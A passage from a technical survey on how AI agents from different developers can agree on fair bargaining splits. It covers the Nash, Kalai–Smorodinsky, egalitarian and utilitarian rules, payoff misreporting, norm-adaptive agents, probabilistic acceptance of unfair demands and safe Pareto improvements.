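- The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. Here that is *x*√(1 − *x*), which is highest when *x* is two-thirds.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution starts from each side's aspiration, the most it could get without pushing the other below its disagreement payoff. It then picks the efficient split at which both sides achieve the same fraction of their aspirations. Both aspirations are 1 here, so *x* = √(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 0.618.
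- The egalitarian solution picks the best split at which both sides gain equally. In this example that leads to the same equation and the same answer.
- The utilitarian solution maximises the sum, *x* + √(1 − *x*), which is highest when *x* is 0.75.

*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) works out the first three for the same payoffs, in an invented tariff negotiation between the European Union and a country that wants to join.

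| Rule | A's share and payoff | B's share | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.577 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.382 | 0.618 |
| Egalitarian | 0.618 | 0.382 | 0.618 |
| Utilitarian | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

The next table gives the total that the agents demand when the two developers have chosen different rules. If the total is above 1, both agents get nothing.

| A's rule | B follows Nash | B follows Kalai–Smorodinsky or egalitarian | B follows utilitarian |
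|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1.000 | 1.049 | 0.917 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky or egalitarian | 0.951 | 1.000 | 0.868 |
| Utilitarian | 1.083 | 1.132 | 1.000 |

If A follows Nash and B follows Kalai–Smorodinsky, the deal fails even though the two rules differ by only about five coins in a hundred. If they swap rules, the deal succeeds and about five coins go unclaimed. Deals fail only in the cells where each side's rule gives that side more than the other side's rule would, and self-interested developers would be likely to pick those rules.

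### The axioms

Economists usually argue for a bargaining solution by listing axioms, general properties that a rule should have, and showing which rules satisfy them. These are the main ones:

- Pareto optimality: the rule always picks a split on the frontier of efficient payoffs.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, they get equal payoffs.
- Scale invariance: measuring one side's payoffs in different units, or from a different zero, doesn't change the split.
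- Contraction independence: if some outcomes become unavailable but the chosen one remains, the choice stays the same.
- Individual monotonicity: new options never hurt a side so long as they leave the other side's aspiration unchanged.
- Strong monotonicity: new options never hurt either side.

| Axiom | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Yes | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | Yes |
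| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with an even-handed tie-break |
| Scale invariance | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Contraction independence | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Individual monotonicity | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strong monotonicity | No | No | Yes | No |

The egalitarian exceptions arise when one side could gain more without making the other worse off, because the rule may leave that gain unused to keep the two sides equal.

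Nash proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies the first four axioms, and the example shows how the proof works. Multiplying A's payoffs by 1.5 and B's by √3 gives each side exactly 1 at the Nash split, and no available pair of payoffs then adds up to more than 2. In a larger problem where every pair that adds up to 2 or less is available, the two sides are interchangeable, so a symmetric and efficient rule must give each side 1. By contraction independence, removing the extra pairs doesn't change that choice. By scale invariance, the rule must then choose the two-thirds split in the original problem.

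Contraction independence is the axiom that critics dispute. Suppose that A and B can have 75 points each, or one can have 100 and the other nothing, or they can hold a lottery over these outcomes. The Nash solution is 75 each. Then a new option gives A 100 and B 70. The product of their points is higher there, so the Nash solution moves to it and B loses five points. B would therefore have had a reason to prevent the new option. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced contraction independence with individual monotonicity, and their rule is the only one that satisfies the revised set of axioms. Here it gives each side about 77 points, through a lottery between the new option and the one that gives B 100.

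The egalitarian rule goes further, since new options never leave anyone worse off under it, but it requires comparing one side's points with the other's. Kıbrıs notes that an axiom that suits one negotiation may not suit another. Developers therefore can't choose a rule from the mathematics alone, but they can use it to see what they give up with each one.

### How the inputs move the split

The next table gives A's share in the original example, in a version where the developers count each of A's points double, and in a version where A has a fallback worth 0.2.

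| Rule | Original | A's payoffs doubled | A has a fallback of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.733 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.694 |
| Egalitarian | 0.618 | 0.390 | 0.725 |
| Utilitarian | 0.750 | 0.938 | 0.750 |

Doubling A's payoffs doesn't change what A wants, but it cuts A's share by more than a third under the egalitarian rule and gives A nearly everything under the utilitarian rule. Two developers who choose either of these rules must also agree on how to compare a point for A with a point for B. Changing the fallback also makes the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules, which agree in the original example, give different splits. It doesn't affect the utilitarian split, because that rule ignores the disagreement point. If A's fallback were worth 0.8, the utilitarian split would still give A only 0.75, and A would do better to walk away. Kıbrıs mentions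 the simple fix of considering only agreements that both sides prefer to no deal.

The result of a rule can also depend on which outcomes are feasible. Suppose the agents may demand only 40, 50 or 60 coins and can't use lotteries. The Nash, egalitarian and utilitarian rules all give A 60 and B 40. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now gives 50/50, because the most A can hope for has fallen to 60 coins. An equal split gives A 83 percent of its aspiration and B 91 percent, while 60/40 gives A all of its aspiration and B only 82 percent. Now suppose A's developer applies this rule to every possible split, gets 61.8 and rounds to the nearest permitted demand, 60. If B's developer applies it only to the three permitted demands and gets 50, the deal fails even though both followed the same rule.

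Each developer could use comparisons like these to check which rule the other's agent applies, by running that agent on a set of published problems. An agent on A's side that demands 0.667 both before and after the doubling is behaving as the Nash solution requires, while one whose demand drops from 0.618 to 0.390 is following the egalitarian rule. The test can't show whether the payoffs an agent receives are true.

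### Honest demands and false payoffs

Once both sides expect the same split, neither gains by changing its demand, so in this respect the agreement enforces itself.

The temptation comes earlier, when the developers report their payoffs and can misstate them. The Nash solution gives a risk-averse side less, so B gains by hiding its risk aversion. If B claims that its payoff is simply its share of the coins, the problem looks symmetric and the rule divides the coins equally. B's share then rises from one-third to one-half, which raises its true payoff from 0.577 to 0.707 and lowers A's from 0.667 to 0.5.

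Kıbrıs models this as a game in which each side chooses what to claim about its payoffs. The table shows B's share under the Nash solution when each side can claim either linear payoffs, like A's, or square-root payoffs, like B's.

| B's claim | A claims linear | A claims square-root |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Square-root | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Each side gets more by claiming linear payoffs, whatever the other claims, so both do and the coins divide equally. Kıbrıs credits the general result to Crawford and Varian, who showed in 1979 that under the Nash solution each side does best to claim the least risk-averse payoffs consistent with its known preferences. With a single good to divide, the outcome is an equal split. Two developers who expect each other to misreport could therefore skip reporting payoffs and agree to split the 100 coins 50/50.

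Lying about payoffs helps a developer only if both developers use the false payoffs to calculate the split. If B's developer trains its agent on false payoffs while A's developer uses the true ones, A demands 0.667, B demands 0.5, and both get nothing.

Other bargaining rules also reward false claims. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, B also reaches one-half by claiming linear payoffs. Under the egalitarian rule, B could get 91 percent of the coins by claiming linear payoffs worth only a tenth as much per coin as A's, because the rule would give it more coins to make up for their lower value. Under the utilitarian rule, B should instead overstate its payoffs, and claiming double their true value would get it all the coins. Changing the scale of B's payoffs doesn't affect the split under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, which are scale invariant, but both rules are vulnerable to false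 claims about fallbacks. If both sides have linear payoffs and A invents a buyer who would pay 20 coins, either rule gives A 60 coins. If both sides invent fallbacks of 60, no split satisfies them and the talks fail.

With several goods, a side can also misreport which ones it wants. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) studied two agents who divide several goods and may report any utility function that is increasing and not risk-loving. One possible benchmark for fairness is a market in which both agents start with equal budgets and buy what they like at prices that balance supply and demand. Sobel proved that if this market also limits how much anyone can ask for, every outcome it produces is an equilibrium of the misreporting game, so misreporting can end in a sensible division. This holds for a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky.

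But Kıbrıs points out that when preferences over several goods are unknown, neither side has a report that is best whatever the other reports, unlike in the single-good case. The developers would have to coordinate on their reports, the same kind of problem the shared rule was meant to solve. Honest developers can disagree too. Stastny and colleagues note that developers may not train their agents in identical simulators, so they could start from different lists of feasible payoffs.

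### Choosing the rule

Since A does best under the utilitarian rule and B under Kalai–Smorodinsky or egalitarian, the choice of rule is a bargaining problem of its own. van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, proposed a way to settle it. Kıbrıs describes the procedure:

1. Each side names a bargaining solution.
2. If the two solutions pick different outcomes, neither side may receive more than its own solution gave it, and all outcomes that break this limit drop out.
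3. The sides apply the same two solutions to what is left, and repeat until the conflict disappears.

Suppose A names the Nash solution and B names Kalai–Smorodinsky. A's rule gives A a payoff of 0.667 and B's rule gives B 0.618, which they can't both have. The first cut lowers the most A can get to 0.667 and the most B can get to 0.618. The Nash outcome is still available, so A's claim stays at 0.667. B's rule divides payoffs in proportion to these new maximums, which gives B only 0.597. The next cut lowers B's claim to 0.587, and it keeps falling towards 0.577, B's payoff under the Nash solution, so B gains nothing by naming the rule it preferred. Van Damme showed that, for a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both sides to name the Nash solution.

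Kıbrıs also reports support for the Nash solution from games in which two players take turns making offers and delay slightly reduces what an agreement is worth to them. Their equilibrium agreement approaches the Nash solution as they become more patient. But researchers have also designed games whose equilibrium is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and others that lead to any of a wide family of rules. Developers who accept van Damme's procedure have already agreed on how to treat conflicting claims. A plain demand game, by contrast, has no second round in which B could lower its claim.

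A developer might still agree to a rule that isn't its favourite, because a failed deal would lower its payoff far more than a switch between rules would. Suppose a developer's agent is A in half of its negotiations and B in the other half, perhaps because the company both buys and sells, and the developer weights both roles equally. Its average payoff is 0.625 under the utilitarian rule, 0.622 under Nash and 0.618 under the other two. If it insists on the utilitarian rule while the other developer insists on Kalai–Smorodinsky, the deal fails whenever its agent is A, for a payoff of 0. When its agent is B, it demands a quarter of the coins, for a payoff of 0.5, so its average is 0.25.

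A developer that always takes A's side has more to gain from the choice of rule, since its payoff is 0.75 under the utilitarian rule and 0.618 under another. Even so, insisting on the utilitarian rule raises its expected payoff only if the other developer gives way more than 82 percent of the time.

Stastny and colleagues accept that developers may reasonably disagree about which rule is fair, but show that some positions are hard to defend. In one of their examples, the players can choose between an agreement that gives them 15 and 10 and one that gives them 1 and 11. The second has a lower total, a less equal split and a lower payoff for the worse-off player, so no even-handed rule would choose it. Two developers who can't agree on one rule could at least exclude outcomes like the second.

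The choice of rule can also matter very little. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (Shedlezki and Agmon, 2026) applies all four rules to a route-planning game. Two agents travel to separate destinations, and at some points on the map they lose less time if they pass through together. A game may have several equilibria, some better for one agent and some for the other. Each rule chooses a lottery over these equilibria, with the time each agent saves as its payoff and travelling alone as the disagreement point. On standard grid maps with more than one equilibrium, each agent's travel time was nearly the same under every rule.

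Developers in such a setting would lose almost nothing by accepting someone else's rule, which should make agreement easier. They would still need to agree on one, because two rules can produce similar travel times while sending the agents to different meeting points, and an agent that waits at the wrong point saves no time. The lottery also requires a random draw that both agents can see.

### A model trained to output the Nash solution

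An ordinary solver can compute the Nash solution when the developers know every feasible payoff, but in real negotiations they often don't. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, trained a neural network to estimate the solution from each side's disagreement point, budget and priorities.

Singh and colleagues used a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. Their model starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a pair of payoffs. For the first half of training, it learned to reproduce the outcomes in its data. They then added a term that rewards a high product of gains and penalises payoffs below the disagreement point or beyond what is feasible. They used the same term to steer the last few refinement steps whenever the model produced an answer.

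The data were 25,000 artificial bargaining problems and two collections of human negotiations, Deal or No Deal and CaSiNo. In CaSiNo, people divide food, water and firewood for a camping trip. A tenth of each dataset was held back for testing. The score is the average product of gains as a percentage of the product at the Nash solution.

| Method | Artificial problems | CaSiNo | Deal or No Deal |
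|---|---|---|---|
| Network that predicts the recorded outcome | 40.1% | 0.03% | 61.8% |
| Diffusion model without steering | 24.3% | 5.6% | 67.5% |
| One correction at the end | 50.6% | 5.9% | 65.7% |
| Steering at every step | 59.3% | 45.7% | 88.1% |
| Steering in the last steps | 99.5% | 54.2% | 88.7% |

The first two rows suggest that agents may not learn a bargaining solution from records of human deals. Singh and colleagues attribute the low scores to the networks copying people who settle early for less than they could have had. With steering in the last steps, the model also gave both sides at least their disagreement payoffs in every test.

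A high score does not guarantee compatible demands. In the 100-coin game, a 54/46 split would score 99.4 percent. If one developer's copy of the model favoured the first seat by that much and the other's favoured the second, both agents could demand 54 coins and get nothing. Singh and colleagues did not test for this, because a single model produces both sides' payoffs. To prevent it, developers could share one finished model and fix its random starting numbers. They could also take a few coins off every demand as a safety margin, but they would waste those coins whenever the two outputs agreed. Lower scores are also ambiguous, since 54.2 percent in the same game could mean 37 coins each or a split of about 84/16.

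The model also assumes that the efficient payoffs always lie on a quarter-circle with a radius of 1. For the 100 coins, the efficient payoffs lie on a straight line, and the quarter-circle's Nash point would have each agent demand 71 coins. The steered model's results on both human datasets imply a best possible product of 0.5, which is the quarter-circle's maximum when both disagreement payoffs are zero. The scores on human data therefore seem to measure closeness to this assumed curve rather than to the best division of the actual items.

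Finally, the model needs both sides' disagreement points and priorities as input, a requirement that Singh and colleagues list as a limitation. When these are private, as in Deal or No Deal, an agent would have to ask for them and would face the misreporting problem again.

### Shared written principles

With language models, developers can use a simpler method, which is to agree on a text and put it in every agent's instructions. Hayler and colleagues call such a text a coordination-friendly definition and tested two versions. They wrote the first by hand. An agent following it should reject any plan that depends on an arbitrary signal, or on a division of roles that the players could just as well reverse. To produce the second, they had a language model repeatedly rewrite the principles and kept the versions that helped separately generated agents coordinate in two small games. The second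 version is about two-thirds shorter. An agent following it should prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations its partner might have.

In the cat-and-dog game, different models had interpreted the same light in opposite ways. The handwritten text led them to show the animal every time and collect the guaranteed 5 points. When models chose each move as they played, the text reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It helped much less when models wrote a complete program for both players in advance, narrowing the gap between self-play and cross-play in only two games. The automatically written text improved on the handwritten one when Grok 4.1 Fast played with a copy of itself, and brought modest gains when different models played together.

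The principles also made agents too cautious. They kept choosing the safe option in games that gave players time to form a convention during play. Hayler and colleagues prefer this caution to the breakdowns that arbitrary conventions cause, but regard avoiding both as an open problem.

All nine games give both players the same reward, so the experiment doesn't show what the principles would do in bargaining. With the 100 coins, the handwritten text would rule out a convention of 60 for the first seat and 40 for the second, since the seats could be reversed, but it would allow both 40 and 50. The automatic text points towards 40, which succeeds with every partner but wastes coins and rewards greed.

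A text for bargaining agents would need to be more specific. It could tell each agent to demand its part of the Nash solution, with payoffs measured in coins and a disagreement point of zero for both sides, which gives each agent 50 of the 100 coins. Hayler and colleagues assume that developers are willing to share a text. This is reasonable when everyone earns the same reward, because nobody profits from ignoring the text. In a negotiation where one side is risk-averse or has another buyer, a developer could adopt the text exactly and still gain by giving false payoffs to its own agent and everyone else.

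## Dealing with partners that follow a different fairness rule

Developers who can't agree on a fairness rule will each train their agents to follow their own, and those agents will meet partners that treat a different split as fair. Stastny and colleagues studied this situation and built agents that can switch rules.

All calculations on the 100 coins in this section are illustrations.

### Two games with rival rules

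One of their games was the repeated concert game, where Bach gives one player 4 and the other 1, and Stravinsky gives each player 2. The other was a coin game on a grid. Two coins appear at a time, a Cooperation coin and a Disagreement coin. The players can collect a Cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, and only the player whose colour matches a Disagreement coin can take it. The players get the highest total by always going for the Cooperation coin, but one of them then gains more than the other. A rule that also values equality lets the worse-off player occasionally take a Disagreement coin.

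Some agents learned by LOLA, which has no explicit welfare function. Others used a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat, a method from Lerer and Peysakhovich. In this method, the developer chooses a welfare function, and the program trains one policy that maximises it and another that punishes the partner by minimising the partner's reward. During play, the agent compares the partner's moves with those the cooperative policy would have made. If the partner seems to be cheating, the agent switches to the punishing policy for a while.

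In both games, scores dropped a little when the agents came from different runs with the same welfare function, and a lot when their welfare functions differed.

A mismatch does the most damage when each agent's rule favours that agent. This probably explains why the mismatched pairs in the coin game scored 0.12 with the roles assigned one way and 0.92 with them swapped. In the low-scoring pairs, the worse-off player probably took Disagreement coins, as the equality rule allows, and was punished by its partner, which followed the rule of maximising the total payoff. Stastny and colleagues did see agents punish moves that served a different but impartial rule. With the roles swapped, the worse-off player tries to maximise the total payoff, so it doesn't take the extra coins that its partner would have allowed.

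The same thing happens in the earlier example where each of the 100 coins is worth half as much to the second player. Both players demand 60 if the first follows the sum rule and the second follows the minimum rule. If they swap rules, both demand 40, and they lose only the 20 coins that neither claims.

These results come from agents that had learned their rule properly. Stastny and colleagues discarded concert-game agents that were trained to maximise the sum of payoffs but settled on Stravinsky. In the coin game, nearly all the LOLA agents favoured equality, so the researchers labelled those slightly closer to the highest total as sum-maximisers. They found little extra failure when agents from the two groups played each other.

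### Agents that switch rules

Ordinary tit-for-tat has two faults when rules differ. In the concert game, it doesn't treat the partner's choice as cheating, but it has no other response, so the two agents keep going to different concerts. In the coin game, it mistakes a different idea of fairness for cheating. Stastny and colleagues therefore built a norm-adaptive agent, which can act on more than one fairness rule and switches according to what its partner does. The developer gives it a list of acceptable welfare functions, and it works as follows:

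1. Choose a function from the list, at random or by preference, and play the cooperative policy for it.
2. If the partner departs from that policy, check whether its moves fit another function on the list.
3. If they do, draw a function from the list again and play by that one.
4. If they fit none of the functions, treat the partner as a cheat and punish it.

The next table gives normalised scores in the coin game. Rows show the rules the first agent accepts, and columns show the rules its partner accepts.

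| First agent accepts | Partner: sum | Partner: sum with penalty | Partner: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Sum with penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

One flexible agent is enough to recover most of the lost score. The pair that scored 0.12 reaches 0.69 if the partner accepts both rules, and 0.91 if the first agent does. But the two agents' lists of accepted rules must overlap, because otherwise no amount of redrawing can bring them to the same rule. In the concert game, pairs failed to coordinate only when their lists had no rule in common.

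The method also requires each agent to know its partner's rewards, and the developer has to write the list and the switching procedure by hand. Stastny and colleagues suggest that future agents could instead learn to discuss which principles to use.

### Why the stubborn partner wins

A high normalised score doesn't show which agent gave way. If one agent accepts both rules and its partner accepts only the sum with a penalty, they can only settle on the partner's rule. The flexible agent keeps redrawing until it reaches that rule, while its partner keeps the same rule throughout.

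Suppose two agents play the 100-coin game repeatedly, each accepts both 60/40 and 40/60, and both draw a rule again after every mismatch. If both draw the two rules equally often, they match half the time and need two rounds on average to agree. If one agent instead draws its favourite rule 90 percent of the time, they still match in half of the rounds, but 90 percent of their agreements follow that agent's favourite. An agent can therefore always draw its favourite rule against a partner that draws evenly without delaying agreement. However, if both agents draw their own, differing favourites 90 percent of the time, they match in only 18 percent of rounds and need between five and six rounds on average.

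Stastny and colleagues argue that no procedure can remove this trade-off entirely. If each rule's strategies form an equilibrium, an agent that sticks to its own rule against a partner following another can earn at most what the partner's rule would have given it. If it could earn more, it would have had a reason to deviate from the equilibrium of the partner's rule. In the concert game, this limits the players to 2 and 1 if each insists on its favourite. In the 100-coin game, two agents that each claim 60 can get at most 40 apiece. An agent that reaches efficient agreements with followers of many rules must give up its equilibrium strategy, which leaves it open to exploitation.

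Without some way to coordinate, agents can do much worse than this limit. If both permanently punish any departure from their own rule, one honest disagreement leaves them punishing each other for the rest of the game.

### Accepting an unfair demand some of the time

An agent can accept some unfair bargains without rewarding greed. In the blog post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests accepting an unfair bargain only if the partner also does worse than it would have done under the fair one.

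The post's example is a prisoner's dilemma over four rounds, where full cooperation gives each player 12 points and constant defection gives each 8. One player thinks 12 each is fair, while the other thinks it should get 13 and its partner 11. They might settle on 10 for the first and 11 for the second. Each considers this unfair, but neither has profited from its claim. To find such a bargain, each player prepares a series of offers that starts from its own fair split and gets worse for both sides at every step. For the 100 coins, an agent could start at 50 each, then accept 45 while its partner gets 49, then 40 while its partner gets 48.

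The post didn't propose accepting at random. A reader suggested that in a comment, with the first player accepting the 11/13 bargain 80 percent of the time. The partner then averages 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12 points, exactly what it would have got from the fair bargain. In general, if *F* is the partner's fair payoff, *D* is the payoff it demands and *d* is what it gets when talks fail, the agent should accept with a probability of at most

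(*F* − *d*)/(*D* − *d*).

If a partner demands 60 of 100 coins when 50 is fair, the agent can accept at most five times in six without letting the partner gain from the demand. At that rate, the partner averages 50 coins and the agent averages 33.3. The partner still loses nothing by being greedy, so Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, recommends accepting slightly less often. *Ultimatum Game*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives a formula by Yudkowsky that does this for every demand. An agent using it accepts a demand for 60 coins about 83 percent of the time and a demand for 90 about 55 percent, so the partner averages just under 50 coins either way.

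These rules apply only when the agent sees its partner's demand before it answers. In a simultaneous game it doesn't, so it has to demand 40 with probability 5/6 and 50 with probability 1/6, whoever its partner is.

| Agent's policy | Earns from a partner demanding 50 | Earns from a partner demanding 60 | Greedy partner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always demand 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Demand 40 five times in six, otherwise 50 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 50 |
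| Always demand 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| See the demand first, accept 60 five times in six | 50 | 33.3 | 50 |

In the simultaneous game, the agent loses 8.3 coins by being flexible whenever it meets a fair partner. Ordinary training wouldn't produce this mixture, because one of the two fixed demands earns more than the mixture on either side of the 20 percent yielding threshold. The mixture is worthwhile only because it affects what partners learn to demand, which can't happen if partners stay fixed during training.

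People behave somewhat like this in the ultimatum game. In one set of results that Arbital reports, responders accepted $5 out of $10 in 96 percent of cases and $4 in 79 percent. Proposers who offered $4 therefore earned $4.74 on average, slightly less than the $4.80 from offering $5. But responders who did well on a test of careful reasoning accepted $4 in 92 percent of cases, so offering them $4 earned an average of $5.52, compared with $4.95 from offering $5.

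### Ways around the acceptance limit

The right acceptance rate depends on how other agents behave. Suppose an agent accepts 83 percent of demands for 60, so a greedy partner averages 49.8 coins. If the partner can't tell agents apart and just over 2 percent of them always give in, demanding 60 becomes more profitable than demanding 50. If the agent accepts only 80 percent, demanding 60 is more profitable only if more than one in six agents always give in. In a reply below the post, Yudkowsky likewise argues that the penalty must be steep enough to outweigh the gains from occasional easy targets.

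A second chance also weakens the limit. If the partner demands 60 coins and, after a refusal, can ask for 50 and get it, it averages 58.3. The agent could commit to ending the talks after one refusal, but then it would lose deals in which the partner had a good reason to come back, such as learning that its other buyer had dropped out. Samin suggests refusing every offer before the partner's final one and using the probability only then. A commenter on Samin's post replied that an agent can't necessarily tell new information from a bargaining tactic.

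The partner may also be able to take its demand to another agent. If that agent has the same policy, the partner can expect 50 coins there, so *d* rises to 50 and the formula gives zero. The first agent would then have to refuse every demand for 60.

Stuart Armstrong, another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, proposed a rule that avoids random refusals by giving each player what the other thinks it deserves. If one player thinks it should get 60 of the 100 coins and the other thinks an equal split is fair, the first receives 50 and the second receives 40. With random refusals, the first would also average 50, but the second would average only 33.3. Neither player can raise its own payoff by exaggerating its claim, since its claim affects only the other player's share.

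But for the same reason, neither player loses anything by exaggerating. A spiteful player could cut its partner's share, or threaten to, without reducing its own. Another reader therefore preferred Yudkowsky's approach, in which a player that makes an unfair claim also lowers its own payoff.

### Making a clash less costly

Developers can change what happens when agents' demands clash, rather than changing the demands themselves. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every side at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduces the idea with two countries that want the same desert. Each country appoints a representative to decide whether to send an army to claim it. If both send armies, they fight a devastating war.

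The countries can instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home but treat a clash of claims as if it were as bad as war. The representatives face the same choices as before, so they should make the same claims, but a clash no longer does any harm. The countries don't have to estimate how likely a clash is or agree on who deserves the desert. Each country's instruction must apply only if the other country gives a matching one, because otherwise one side could send its army against an unarmed rival.

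*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) applies this to computer programs that can read each other's code. Each program works out what the two original demands would lead to. If the demands clash, the programs look for a better outcome that both accept, and they keep the original demands if they find none. The programs could clash again here, with one proposing 50/50 and the other 60/40. To avoid this, each program announces a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program, and they choose an efficient outcome from the overlap.

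DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player is willing to include enough outcomes to guarantee both sides at least the lowest payoff they would receive in any efficient agreement. With demands of 40, 50 and 60, this minimum is 40 coins each, the same result as under Armstrong's rule when both players claim 60. A player can safely offer its partner 40 because the partner could have got that much by giving in. If the players can choose any split of the 100 coins, one efficient agreement gives a player nothing, so the guaranteed minimum is zero.

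With a minimum of 40 in the three-demand game, an agent that demands 50 would earn 50 from a fair partner and 40 from a greedy one, so it would never do better by yielding. A partner that demands 60 against it would get 40 instead of the 50 it could have had by being fair. That is a loss of 10 coins, compared with 50 without the minimum.

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, raises the general concern that agents may demand more at the start if they expect a mild outcome when bargaining fails, and that their partners may then refuse to take part. The agenda also reports a possible flaw in the guarantee: a partner has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively with an agent that always offers the minimum. Making the offer conditional on the partner's conduct might fix this, but the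 agenda leaves the proof for later.

Most of this work is theoretical. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) reports that there were no known earlier experiments on safe Pareto improvements. It tests language models on a related idea, in which an agent treats threats against a harmless substitute target as seriously as threats against what its owner values. The tests involved threats rather than competing demands for a surplus. The assumption that agents can read each other's code is also a strong one for trained neural networks, though Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments that the other side can verify only afterwards.

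### Honest disagreement and self-serving claims

A partner that demands 60 coins may sincerely follow a rule that gives it 60, or it may want 60 and pick a rule to justify it. An agent can't tell which from a single demand, but it doesn't need to know if it accepts such demands five times in six, or slightly less, because then neither kind of partner gains by demanding 60. However, some deals with sincere partners will fail.

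A norm-adaptive agent is more trusting because it checks only whether the partner's moves fit a rule on its list. A selfish partner can pass by copying whichever acceptable rule gives it the most, but the list limits how much it can gain. If the list contains only 50/50 and 60/40, the partner can gain ten coins by pretending to follow the 60/40 rule, but the agent will treat a demand for 90 as cheating.

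Swapping roles gives better evidence. When coins are worth half as much to the second player, a partner that honestly follows the sum rule demands 60 in the first role and 40 in the second, while a partner that only wants more demands 60 in both. But this test takes several games, and a cheat could follow the rule in both roles when little is at stake and drop it when the stakes are high. The test also doesn't work with a partner that always has the same role, such as a company that only buys.

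A partner's statements about fairness are weaker evidence than its actions. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiations between language models, records appeals to fairness without judging their sincerity, and detects empty ones by comparing them with the final actions. A partner can also sound tougher than it is. In the traffic negotiations of Zhou and colleagues, agents sometimes lowered their claims while continuing to argue.

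The acceptance formula can't determine which idea of fairness is right, so it protects a fair split only if enough agents already agree on what is fair. *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum*, a comment in an online discussion, points out that a responder could use the same formula to demand $8 out of $10. When splitting the 100 coins, an agent that considers 80 its fair share would accept an equal split at most 40 percent of the time, so its partner would average no more by offering 50 coins than the 20 it would keep by offering 80.

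Random acceptance also works best when partners know about it before they choose their demands. Samin argues that an agent should respond to a demand the same way even if the partner committed to it earlier, since partners would otherwise rush to commit. The CLR agenda's author replies that a partner may have committed while expecting a softer agent. In the agenda's example, two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource before either can check what the other did. Random acceptance can't produce a deal there, because neither successor is free to accept less.

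An agent could also revise its idea of fairness when partners keep rejecting splits it considers fair, but then partners could change its mind simply by refusing. Samin would allow this among children who are learning a shared standard, but not with strangers, especially not if it moves the agent towards a lopsided split. A commenter objected that honest estimates of a fair deal may differ widely in complicated negotiations, so an agent that never revised its own could lose almost as many deals as one that never gave in.

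## Making fairness conditional on the partner's conduct

An agent that meets the same partner repeatedly can offer fair terms and withdraw them if the partner is greedy. The partner then has a reason to be fair, even when the agent would otherwise let it take more. All calculations with the 100 coins in this section are illustrations.

### What a second meeting adds

An agent that always demands 50 already deters greed, but one that expects many demands of 60 may want to open with 40 so that the first deal succeeds. Suppose it meets each partner twice. In the second round, it demands 50 from a partner that asked for 50, and all 100 coins from a partner that asked for 60. A greedy partner gets 60 coins and then nothing, while a fair one gets 50 twice. If the partner values a coin next round at a fraction *δ* of a coin now, greed earns it less when

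60 < 50 + 50*δ*, that is, when *δ* > 0.2.

The fraction can also stand for the chance of meeting again. If only one partner in ten ever returns, the threat is too weak.

The threat is weaker still if the players can demand only 40, 50 or 60. The agent's harshest punishment is then to demand 60, which still leaves the partner 40 if it gives way. A greedy partner gains ten coins in the first round and loses ten in the second, so a partner that prefers coins sooner will be greedy. With two rounds of punishment, greed leaves the partner worse off if *δ* + *δ*² is above 1, which requires a *δ* above about 0.62. However, the agent loses nothing by punishing once the partner gives way, since the agent collects 60.

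In a single meeting, the agent has no later round in which to respond to its partner's conduct. The last round of a longer series has the same problem if both sides know it is the last. Other parties can sometimes impose consequences instead. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tests language models that can't repay each other directly but can gossip publicly about how others behaved. *CoopEval* (2026) adds mechanisms to one-round dilemmas, such as a mediator that chooses moves for the players who delegate to it. These mechanisms change the agent's setting, so its developer can't provide them through training alone.

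### Steering a partner that is still learning

Opponent shaping trains an agent to influence what its partner learns, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning treats the partner as fixed. The idea began with LOLA, which Stastny and colleagues used in the concert game. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) trains each agent to do well after its partner's predicted next learning step. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma this led to tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. But LOLA assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet, and *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant". The computation LOLA needs also grows with the square of the agent's size, which makes it impractical for language models. *LOQA* (2024) instead trains the agent to influence how much each move is worth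 to the partner, which avoids calculating the partner's learning step.

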